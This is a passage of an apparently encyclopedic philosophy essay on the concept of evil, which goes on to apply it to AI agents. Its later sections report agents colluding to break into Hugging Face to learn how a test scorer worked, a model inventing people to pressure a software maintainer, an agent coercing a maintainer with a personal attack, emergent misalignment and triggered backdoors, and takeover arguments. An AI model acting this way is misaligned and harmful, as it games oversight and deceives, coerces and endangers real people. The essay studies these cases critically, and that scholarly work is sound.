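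Calder's version is better because pressure that excuses a man on the first day may not excuse him after a year. Cole reports in *Deliver us from Evil* that Calder also worries that surprising features of a situation affect people constantly, so if every such influence counts as pressure, hardly anyone ever acts freely enough to be evil. Calder thinks most people could become evil in a bad enough environment and should be wary of such environments.

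Barry offers a different way to avoid calling most people evil. He argues that an act is evil only if the person feels no compunction about it, meaning no regret, remorse or shame. Many perpetrators of genocide suffer from guilt, nightmares and depression afterwards, and some of the German policemen who took part in massacres drank heavily. Barry concludes that very many perpetrators do terrible wrong without doing evil. But this would mean that if Major Trapp's tears expressed remorse, the massacre at Józefów could be something less than evil. It is more plausible that Trapp did evil, and that any remorse he felt is a reason to hesitate before calling him an evil person.

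Russell also requires the disposition to be hard to change, so that an evil person is, for practical purposes, a "write-off" whom nobody can expect to reform by moral argument. Calder objects by comparing two characters. Darlene has a fixed disposition to do evil and hardly resists it. Geoff has the same disposition but is so capricious that he might lose it next month. If Darlene is evil now, Geoff seems to be evil now too, because a chance of reform doesn't change what someone is like today, though it is a good reason to treat him differently.

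### The mirror thesis

Some philosophers try to work out what evil people are like using the mirror thesis, which says that an evil person is a perverse mirror image of a moral saint. Haybron uses it to support his own account, arguing that since saints are almost perfectly devoted to the good, evil people must be almost perfectly cut off from it.

Barry draws a different conclusion. He thinks a moral saint has the best kinds of virtue, such as justice and kindness, to a very high degree, and an evil person has the worst kinds of vice to a very high degree. Someone who is astonishingly rude isn't evil, because rudeness is a minor vice, and neither is someone with only a faint streak of malice. Bob's cruelty is both grave and intense, so he is evil despite his kindness at the care home.

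Russell rejects the mirror thesis because he thinks saints must be admirable in every respect, whereas evil people can have some admirable traits. A terrorist, for example, may need courage and loyalty to carry out an attack. Barry replies that real saints have faults too. Martin Luther King was unfaithful to his wife, and Albert Schweitzer, who ran a hospital in Africa, played the piano when he could have been treating patients. If saints can have a few vices, then evil people can have a few virtues and still be their mirror image.

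This answers Russell, but it also makes the mirror thesis less useful. Haybron and Barry both accept the thesis but disagree about whether Bob is evil because they have different ideas of sainthood. Asking how many faults a saint may have is unlikely to settle the question for anyone who is unsure.

*Evil and Moral Detachment* raises another objection to Barry, which is that extreme vices explain very little. Someone who wonders how a man could bring himself to torture children won't learn much from hearing that he is extremely vicious. Barry's account also doesn't fit Arendt's portrait of Eichmann, whose thoughtlessness might have been harmless in another time and place. The paper proposes instead that saints and evil people are both free from conflict between morality and the other things they care about. Saints make morality part of what matters most to them, while evil people remove moral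 concern from their characters. That would explain how evil people can do terrible things so calmly, but the account seems to exclude Bob, who still has moral concern for the old.

Barry also claims that an evil person must be the morally worst sort of person. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Evil and Moral Psychology*, a review of his later book, calls this a very demanding thesis. On Barry's view, if Hitler's hatred made him a worse sort of man than Eichmann, then Eichmann was not evil. But some evil acts are worse than others, and there is no obvious reason why evil people must all be equally bad.

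### Whether evil people are a separate kind

If evil people were a separate kind, psychologists might expect to find a gap between them and everyone else. *The Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) examined what nine malevolent traits, including sadism, spitefulness, psychopathy and narcissism, have in common. Among more than 2,500 people, those who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others, and a single underlying tendency accounted for much of the overlap. The researchers call it the dark factor of personality, or D. It is the tendency to pursue one's own interests while disregarding, accepting or even enjoying the harm to others, along with beliefs that seem to justify doing so.

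Everyone has some level of D, just as everyone has some level of general intelligence. This alone doesn't prove that malevolence is continuous, because a questionnaire can give people scores on a scale even if they belong to two distinct groups. Edens and colleagues looked for two such groups in *Psychopathic, Not Psychopath* (2006), using assessments of 876 offenders, and found that psychopathic offenders differed from the others only in degree.

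There can be evil people at the far end of a continuum, just as there are very tall people although nobody can say exactly where tallness begins. But a high D score doesn't make someone evil, since an unscrupulous salesman might score very high and never do anyone serious harm.

D scores also vary with social conditions. *Aversive societal conditions explain differences in "dark" personality across countries and US states* (Zettler and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nearly 1.8 million people in 183 countries. Average scores were somewhat higher where there had been more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about two decades earlier. The participants chose to fill in an online questionnaire, so they may not be typical of their countries, and the study can't prove that these conditions made anyone more malevolent. Still, the result is what one would expect if Calder is right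 about the influence of bad environments.

### Demons and explanations

Evil-sceptics keep the words "right" and "wrong" but would drop "evil". One of their arguments is that the word implies the existence of demons, or at least of people who are not quite human. Phillip Cole set out to write a book proving that people can make others suffer purely for its own sake, but after studying murderers, torturers and the perpetrators of the Holocaust, he came to think that the idea of evil made no sense. He now believes that it belongs to mythology. In his view, calling a man evil casts him as the villain of a story, and nobody asks about a villain's history because the plot only needs him to be wicked.

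Eve Garrard and Claudia Card reply that there is also a secular idea of evil. The revised definition is an example, since it mentions only harm, knowledge and justification. Cole accepts that philosophers have subtle theories, but thinks these theories have little influence on newspapers and politicians, who still talk about monsters. Formosa, in *The Problems with Evil*, answers a similar complaint about the word's religious past. People once called it evil to play cards, work on Sundays or charge interest, but their mistake about cards is no reason to stop calling torture evil.

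The sceptics' next argument is that the word "evil" explains nothing. The historian Inga Clendinnen thinks calling someone evil amounts to saying that nobody can understand him. Cole's example is the murder of two-year-old James Bulger by two ten-year-old boys in England in 1993. Other boys with similar backgrounds did little harm. Cole thinks that calling these two evil only names people's puzzlement about the difference, even though it seems to supply the missing cause.

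Garrard and Russell reply that "wrong" doesn't explain why people act either, yet nobody proposes to drop it. They also think that "evil" can partly explain an act. Garrard believes that an evil person is deaf to the strongest reasons against what he is doing, so calling his act evil helps explain how he could do it. Russell thinks that when we call a killer an evil person, we are saying that he has a lasting disposition and wasn't acting out of character.

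Cole replies that in Garrard's account only the deafness explains anything. He argues that we call the deafness evil only because of what it leads to, so the label adds nothing to the explanation. He is largely right. We learn from "The glass broke because it was fragile" that a light knock may have been enough, but anyone who wants to know why the glass was fragile has to study glass. Similarly, people who want to prevent murders by children need to know about neglect, violence and how children influence one another. But we use the word "evil" mainly to condemn, and it can serve that purpose well without explaining anything.

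### Whether the word licenses cruelty

Friedrich Nietzsche made the most famous argument that the word is dangerous. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he claims that weak and oppressed people invented the idea of evil out of envy and hatred, to take revenge on the strong. He thinks the idea teaches people to value relief from suffering above creativity and achievement.

Card replies that when victims call their treatment evil, this is often a healthy recognition that someone has wronged them. She adds that sceptics' motives deserve as much suspicion as anyone's, since asking why people use the word is less daunting than preventing atrocities. That may be unfair to some sceptics, but Nietzsche has no answer to the simpler point that a slave's resentment doesn't make slavery any better. Formosa also points out that torture and genocide destroy far more creativity than moral condemnation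 does.

Modern sceptics worry more about how people treat those they call evil. The encyclopedia suggests that when President George W. Bush called terrorists "evildoers" and three countries an "axis of evil", he made mistreatment of suspects more likely and peaceful relations less likely. Formosa describes how, during the Rwandan genocide, Hutu officials told people that Tutsis were devils with horns, hoofs and tails, and ordered them killed.

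Card answers that people also abuse the words "right" and "wrong", so if abuse were reason enough to drop a moral word, we would have to drop them all. A sceptic can reply that "evil" is worse because it is the harshest condemnation available, and because some people take it to mean that the person is beyond reform. Formosa's answer is stronger. He thinks we demonise others out of fear and because we habitually blame outsiders' bad acts on their characters and our own on circumstances. Those tendencies would survive if everyone stopped saying "evil". Rwandan propagandists also called Tutsis cockroaches, which demonised them without using any moral vocabulary.

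The word also has uses that its replacements may lack. Card thinks it helps people decide which wrongs to prevent first. For example, she would put ending domestic violence ahead of securing equal pay. She also thinks a clear idea of evil can set limits on how people fight it, since a government that tortures terrorists is itself doing what it condemns.

These replies work better for evil acts than for evil persons. Cole notes that Russell himself accepts that if calling an enemy a moral write-off is demonising him, then so is judging him to be an evil person. Matthew Kramer goes further and argues that a community has a duty to execute the perpetrators of extreme evil because their continued existence taints it. The legal scholar Carol Steiker replies that nobody can draw a clear line between extreme and ordinary evil, or see far enough into people's minds to know who has crossed it. *Irredeemable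 Evildoers as Post-Persons* (2026) argues that some evildoers may no longer count as persons on certain theories of personhood. The philosophers who make these arguments are careful, but less careful people could easily use the arguments against prisoners or enemies.

Cole thinks that moral horror doesn't require a theory of evil people. Garrard and David McNaughton had used the case of a fighter in the Congo who killed and dismembered a man, forced the man's wife to gather the body parts into a heap, and raped her on top of it. The journalist Adam Hochschild, who reported the crime, attributed such acts to greed, fear, manipulative leaders and the example of others, without using the word "evil" in his article. His article shows that someone can be horrified by a crime and try to understand it without the word. But Hochschild's explanation doesn't make the crime less evil, and he could have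 used the word without giving up any part of that explanation.

### Belief in pure evil

In *Angels and Demons Are Among Us*, Webster and Saucier (2013) developed a questionnaire to measure how far people accept the idea of evil that Cole fears. It covers belief in pure evil, which includes the idea that some people harm others simply because they enjoy it and will never change. People who scored higher were more likely to support the death penalty and torture, and less likely to support rehabilitating criminals.

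In *Demons are everywhere* (2015), the same researchers asked students to recommend a punishment for a man who had confessed to murder. In one version he had stereotypically evil traits, and in the other he seemed more ordinary. Students demonised him more when he had the evil traits. But those who believed more strongly in pure evil wanted harsher punishment in both versions, partly because they were more inclined to demonise him and to want retribution. *Fighting the Good Fight* (Campbell and Vollhardt, 2014) found that belief in evil was associated with support for violent policies.

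None of these researchers could randomly assign people to believe in pure evil, so a generally punitive outlook might produce both the belief and the support for harsh sentences. The questionnaires also measure a belief about what evildoers are like, and someone can reject that belief and still call the murder of James Byrd evil. A better test of the sceptics' claim would vary only the word. Some mock jurors would hear the prosecutor call the crime evil, others would hear him call the defendant evil, and the rest would hear neither.

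## The definition applied to artificial agents

The zombie prison guard is imaginary, but AI agents have begun to act against real people and organisations without anyone telling them to. A language model is a program that has learnt to produce text from enormous numbers of examples. An AI agent is a language model that can also run commands and use other software until it finishes a task. Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, in text that developers call the chain of thought.

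### Two attacks in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and retrieve a secret piece of data from a target program by using one particular weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

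According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use could never lead to the data. They had worked out the data in another way, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have handed in the data and passed.

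The other attack took place later that month, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

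Investigators write about what the agents "believed" and "wanted". Those words are hard to avoid, but investigators observed only what the agents wrote and did, along with some measurements of activity inside the models. Anything further about the agents' minds is an inference.

### Suffering, empathy and understanding

Neither attack seems to meet the suffering condition. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The break-in at Hugging Face must have caused its staff a lot of work and worry, but there is no sign that anyone died or suffered severely. An attempt can still count if acts of its kind normally cause serious harm. Malicious code in a popular program could stop a hospital's computers, but it is more often used to steal passwords or money, so the attack on the software project probably doesn't meet the condition that way either.

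If current agents feel nothing, they trivially meet the original empathy condition, but their behaviour does not show whether they feel anything. Some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who called this "rational sacrifice" for the greater good. In people, such behaviour might come from fellow feeling. If the agents had such feeling, it would be as selective as that of Colin, the guard who sits up with his sick daughter and leaves a prisoner to freeze, because very few agents hesitated over what they were doing to Hugging Face. But the agents may have learnt in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which requires no feeling.

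If an artificial agent can help its peers without feeling warmth toward them, its attack on a stranger need not come from coldness either. An agent that helps a child with her homework lacks empathy just as much as one that breaks into a company, so the empathy condition cannot separate harmful from harmless conduct in machines.

The agency condition requires the ability to understand moral reasons and act on them. Wijk and colleagues say the agents realised that the break-in was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for some hours, more than 90 per cent soon took part. At least one declined and, in Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase of its reasoning, described the attack as malicious.

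That agent seems to have noticed a moral reason, given it weight and changed its plans, which are the three things Semler thinks a moral agent must be able to do. But a language model's output varies from one run to the next, so a single refusal among hundreds could be luck, and repeating the situation is a better test. In an assessment of four other incidents, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target in its exercise. When researchers re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

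So a morally relevant fact affects what this model does, but it is less clear whether the model understands why the fact is relevant. It may only have learnt that trainers penalise unauthorised attacks, as a three-year-old learns that pinching her brother makes her mother cross. Current agents come closer to meeting the agency condition than a cat does, but nobody has shown that they meet it.

### Indifferent machines

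The empathy condition does little to settle whether an artificial agent is evil, so much depends on the intention condition. In the best-known argument about dangerous AI, the machine would probably not intend harm at all. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, wrote that an AI would neither hate nor love you, but that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

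His argument relies on two claims, which he restated in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (Caplan, 2016). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a cleverer machine is not automatically kinder. The second, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different goals will need many of the same things, such as raw materials. His example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no hostility towards people, but leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, though he was unsure about some of the jargon.

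Under the strict intention condition, the paperclip maximiser would not do evil even if it killed everyone, because its goal is to use people's atoms, and its plan would work just as well if they could somehow survive without them. The same is true of the cost-cutting factory owner, although the owner would have been pleased if the villagers had lived and the maximiser would not. The revised condition covers both cases because knowingly accepting the deaths is enough to meet it.

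Whether the machine does evil then depends on whether it can act on moral reasons, as the agency condition requires. Yudkowsky's restatement includes the claim that moral internalism is false, which would allow a machine to know that killing is wrong and not care. But if the machine could only ever act to make paperclips, it could not act on moral reasons any more than a rattlesnake can. It might therefore not be evil, however destructive it was, although its builders might be.

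The break-in at Hugging Face fits Yudkowsky's picture fairly well. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the company had information that might help. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, the break-in felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Mother Jones reports. She could be right even if no agent has ever wanted to harm anyone.

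### Spiteful machines

Some researchers worry that an AI might want to harm others. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting, at least under some conditions, to frustrate other people's preferences for its own sake. A spiteful agent therefore meets the strict intention condition whenever it acts on its spite. But the act isn't necessarily evil, since frustrating someone's preferences can be as trivial as hiding her keys.

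Spite could make conflicts between AI systems more likely. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* explains that a spiteful agent is less averse to a destructive fight because the fight also harms its rival, and that it gains more from winning because the rival ends up with less.

Suppose two agents can share 10 units of some resource equally or fight over it. A fight destroys 4 units, and the winner takes the remaining 6. An agent that cares only about its own share does better by fighting only if its chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Suppose instead that an agent is spiteful and subtracts half a point from its own score for every unit its rival gets. For this agent, sharing is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, winning is worth 6, and losing is worth −3, so it does better by fighting if its chance of winning is above about 61 per cent. A rival may give way to an agent known for its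 readiness to fight, so spite does not always increase the total losses from conflict.

Competition might produce spite. If developers reward a game-playing system for finishing ahead of its rivals, taking 10 points off a rival is worth as much as gaining 10. Training could leave the system with a lasting preference for its rivals to do badly, even when there is nothing to win. Spite might also come from punishment. An agent may have to punish cheats to deter them, and training might teach it to value the punishment itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants research on ways to punish that don't reinforce vengefulness but still leave AIs capable of deterrence.

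Removing spite also has a risk, because other systems may offer an AI worse deals if they know it will not retaliate out of spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* still judges reducing spite moderately more likely to do good than harm. All of this is theory about how training might go wrong, and nobody has shown that training has produced a spiteful agent.

### How to tell malice from disregard

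We can usually only guess whether a person's plan would have failed if the victim had been unharmed. With an AI agent, researchers can test this by putting the agent back in the same position hundreds of times and changing one detail.

To look for malice in the attack on the software project, researchers could give the agent an equally easy way to finish its task that involved nobody else. If it kept choosing to pressure the maintainer, it would seem to be drawn to the pressure itself. They could also have the maintainer approve the code at once and see whether the messages stopped. Finally, they could give the agent a chance to upset him that was unrelated to the task and used up some of its limited time. An agent that repeatedly took that chance would be like the students who did tedious work to blast an innocent opponent with noise.

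Neither attack has produced evidence of this sort. AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product. Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the task in its four incidents, but it was judging its own models, and METR has not yet completed an independent investigation of those incidents.

An agent can also intend harm without malice. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent named MJ Rathbun that proposed a change to the software library matplotlib. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack to coerce him into reversing his decision. If that is the right explanation, the agent intended to damage the maintainer's reputation as a means to an end, which meets even the strict intention condition. If the agent had kept attacking him after he gave in, spite would be a better explanation. In either case, a nasty article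 is not serious enough to be evil.

Establishing what an agent knowingly accepts is harder. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly wrote that the internet it could reach was only a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this as the model's belief, but later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what it wrote. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

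Weakening the model's belief that it was in a simulation made little difference to how often it attacked, so its talk of a simulation looks more like an excuse than a reason. The factory owner who shreds his chemist's report unread has a similar excuse, since he can say he didn't know what it said.

Newer findings about the software project suggest the same thing. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports on analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October 2026. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might harm them but went on anyway. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.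 The task's difficulty can't fully explain this, because the other models mostly did not attack under similar conditions.

Given these results, we can reasonably say that Mythos 5 knowingly accepted a risk of harm, if "knowingly" means only that information about the harm appeared in its reasoning and barely affected its conduct. The results do not suggest that it wanted anyone to suffer.

The evidence about OpenAI's agents is less reliable. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine more than a thousand very long records, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

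### Emergent misalignment

The most striking examples of apparent malice in AI have come from laboratory experiments. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on a narrow set of 6,000 short exchanges. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them.

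The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes answered that AIs should enslave human beings, praised Nazi leaders as dinner guests, or gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. In 2026 *Nature* published a later version of the work, in which the rate reached 50 per cent in some cases.

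Their controls help to explain the effect. A model trained on secure code gave no such answers. A model trained on the same flawed code gave them only very rarely if the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a computer security class. Since flawed code alone was not enough, the affected model seems to have generalised from examples in which an assistant secretly betrays the person it is helping, and become more likely to write like a treacherous character. The researchers also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request included a certain trigger. Its answers on other subjects seemed normal until the trigger appeared.

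Later work suggests that narrow fine-tuning acts on tendencies a model already has, rather than creating a new set of aims. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They found that patterns of activity in the model before fine-tuning could help predict which questions would later get worse answers. They also tried several training schedules, looking for a model that learnt the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

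A person who sincerely said he wanted to enslave humanity would have a frightening aim, even if he never acted on it. The same statement from a language model is weaker evidence that it aims at suffering, because language models can write in the voice of almost any character. In most of these tests, the model also only answers a question, with no victim and no plan. A model that threatens humanity in one answer and gives a helpful recipe in the next doesn't show the steady pursuit of harm that we would expect from a malicious agent.

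The effect also seems easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore a model. Luke Russell thinks an evil person's disposition is very hard to change, so on his view one that such brief training removes would hardly qualify as evil.

An agent that writes like a villain can still do harm, even if it is only playing a role, because it may have access to something like a person's bank account. Researchers could test whether such a model has anything like an aim by giving it tools and a harmless way to finish its task, then counting how often it takes extra steps to hurt someone.

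### Scoring an "evil" persona

If malice depends partly on which character a model writes as, that character may be measurable. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, tried to do this for several traits, including evil. They gave a language model a description of the trait in a sentence or two, and it wrote opposing instructions, some asking for evil answers and others for helpful ones. The researchers then put the same questions to a model under both sets of instructions and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

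The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If they averaged (3, 1) in the evil answers and (1, 2) in the others, the vector would be (2, −1). To steer the model towards evil at a strength of 0.5, the researchers would add (1, −0.5) to its activations as it wrote. Subtracting the vector would steer the model away from evil. Another language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, from 0 to 100.

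Such a score depends heavily on the definition of evil behind it. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a later paper that also extracts persona vectors, defines the evil persona as actively trying to harm and manipulate people and make them suffer "out of malice and hatred". It adds that evil entities get satisfaction from human pain. This definition is much narrower than the revised one and closer to McGinn's account of an evil character. It covers the factory owner who hates the villagers but not the one who poisons them to save money. The Hugging Face agents would probably score close to zero on it, because they wrote about scorers and passwords, not hatred.

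The score also applies to text, not acts. A response that gloats about making humanity weep might score 95 and hurt nobody, while one that politely tells a patient to take ten times the safe dose might score 5 and kill her. An answer that scores 80 is therefore not twice as evil as one that scores 40, although it may sound much more evil. Steering strength has the same limitation, since doubling the amount that researchers add to a model's activations doesn't double the intended harm. *Steering at the Source* lists evil beside personas such as "humorous", "passionate" and "loser", which suggests that such methods identify something closer to a manner of writing than to a moral quality.

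The vectors are still useful as a warning. Chen and colleagues used them to detect when fine-tuning was moving a model towards a trait, and to identify in advance which training examples were likely to do so. A developer who sees a model moving towards the evil persona has good reason to investigate, even without knowing how serious the problem is.

### Whether the attacks were evil

Both July attacks seem to fail the suffering condition, so neither was evil under the original or revised definition, even if Mythos 5 knowingly accepted a risk to the maintainer and the project's users. The strict intention condition also excludes the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody's suffering would have helped the agents learn about the scorer.

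The question would be harder if the maintainer had approved the code, it had shut down a hospital's computers, and three patients had died. If the agent had also mentioned this danger in its reasoning before going ahead, its act would meet the revised intention and suffering conditions. Whether the act was evil would then depend on whether the agent could understand moral reasons. We don't yet know whether it could, and its calling the act unethical would not be enough to settle that.

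Claudia Card's theory avoids this difficulty. Under it, neither July attack would be an evil, because nobody's life became intolerable. But the deaths in the hospital would be an evil if any person had culpably caused or tolerated a foreseeable danger, even if the agent had no mind. Since Card includes negligence, the people at fault could be well-meaning people who ran the test to make AI safer.

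Floridi and Sanders's 2004 theory leads to a different verdict on the agents themselves. To count as morally evil, an agent need only be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and have crossed a moral threshold. OpenAI's agents responded to messages, worked for long periods without human direction and changed their methods as they learnt, so they probably meet the first three conditions. If the threshold is never to enter someone's computers without permission, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were morally evil and the one that refused to join was not. As with the hospital pump, this verdict can help a developer decide which agents to shut down, but it does not show that any of them did evil in the narrow sense.

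### Developers and users

Under all three theories, people can be held responsible when an artificial agent does something that nobody asked for. Applying the four-part definition requires judging developers and users as agents themselves, based on what they intended or knowingly accepted.

OpenAI had some warning. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by breaking out of test environments or hiding what they had done. Wijk and colleagues report that in late June agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and worked on the weakness. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again the next day. OpenAI tried to fix the problem, so its mistake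 looks more like carelessness or misjudgment than like the factory owner's decision to open the pipe knowing that people will die. However, Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

AISI accepts that its choices contributed to the attack on the software project. It deliberately gave the agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters. It also set up some tasks in a way that led the agent to conclude wrongly that no permitted solution existed, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

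Testing dangerous systems is justified because a test that is too gentle may miss what a system can do, but this justifies only the risks that the test needs. A surgeon may cut a patient open to remove a tumour, but not with a dirty knife. Anthropic intended the test environments to be cut off from the internet and believes that its four incidents would not have happened if they had been, so the connection served no purpose in those tests.

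Anthropic is also responsible for the model. The company could not find a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its tests before release did not reveal how serious the problem was. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. This is partly excusable because nobody can test everything, but Anthropic had already described milder recklessness in its earlier models.

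Such excuses get weaker as the reports accumulate. A manager might read about the July attacks and then run the same model on the open internet, with the same filters off and nobody watching, because a safer test would delay a product by a month. If people died, he would have done evil under the revised definition, however sincerely he hoped that nothing would go wrong, because he knowingly accepted a grave risk for a trivial reason.

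Users can also do evil through an agent. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get an elderly tenant out by the end of the month, whatever it takes. The agent sends her forged court papers and threats from invented neighbours until she has a breakdown. If the landlord has seen it do this to another tenant, he has knowingly accepted serious harm. If he expected polite letters, he has not done evil under the revised definition, though Card could still blame him for failing to check. On Floridi and Sanders's theory, the agent is evil because it is the source of the harm, and the landlord's responsibility is a separate matter. Shutting down the agent would protect other tenants but would not make up for what the landlord did.
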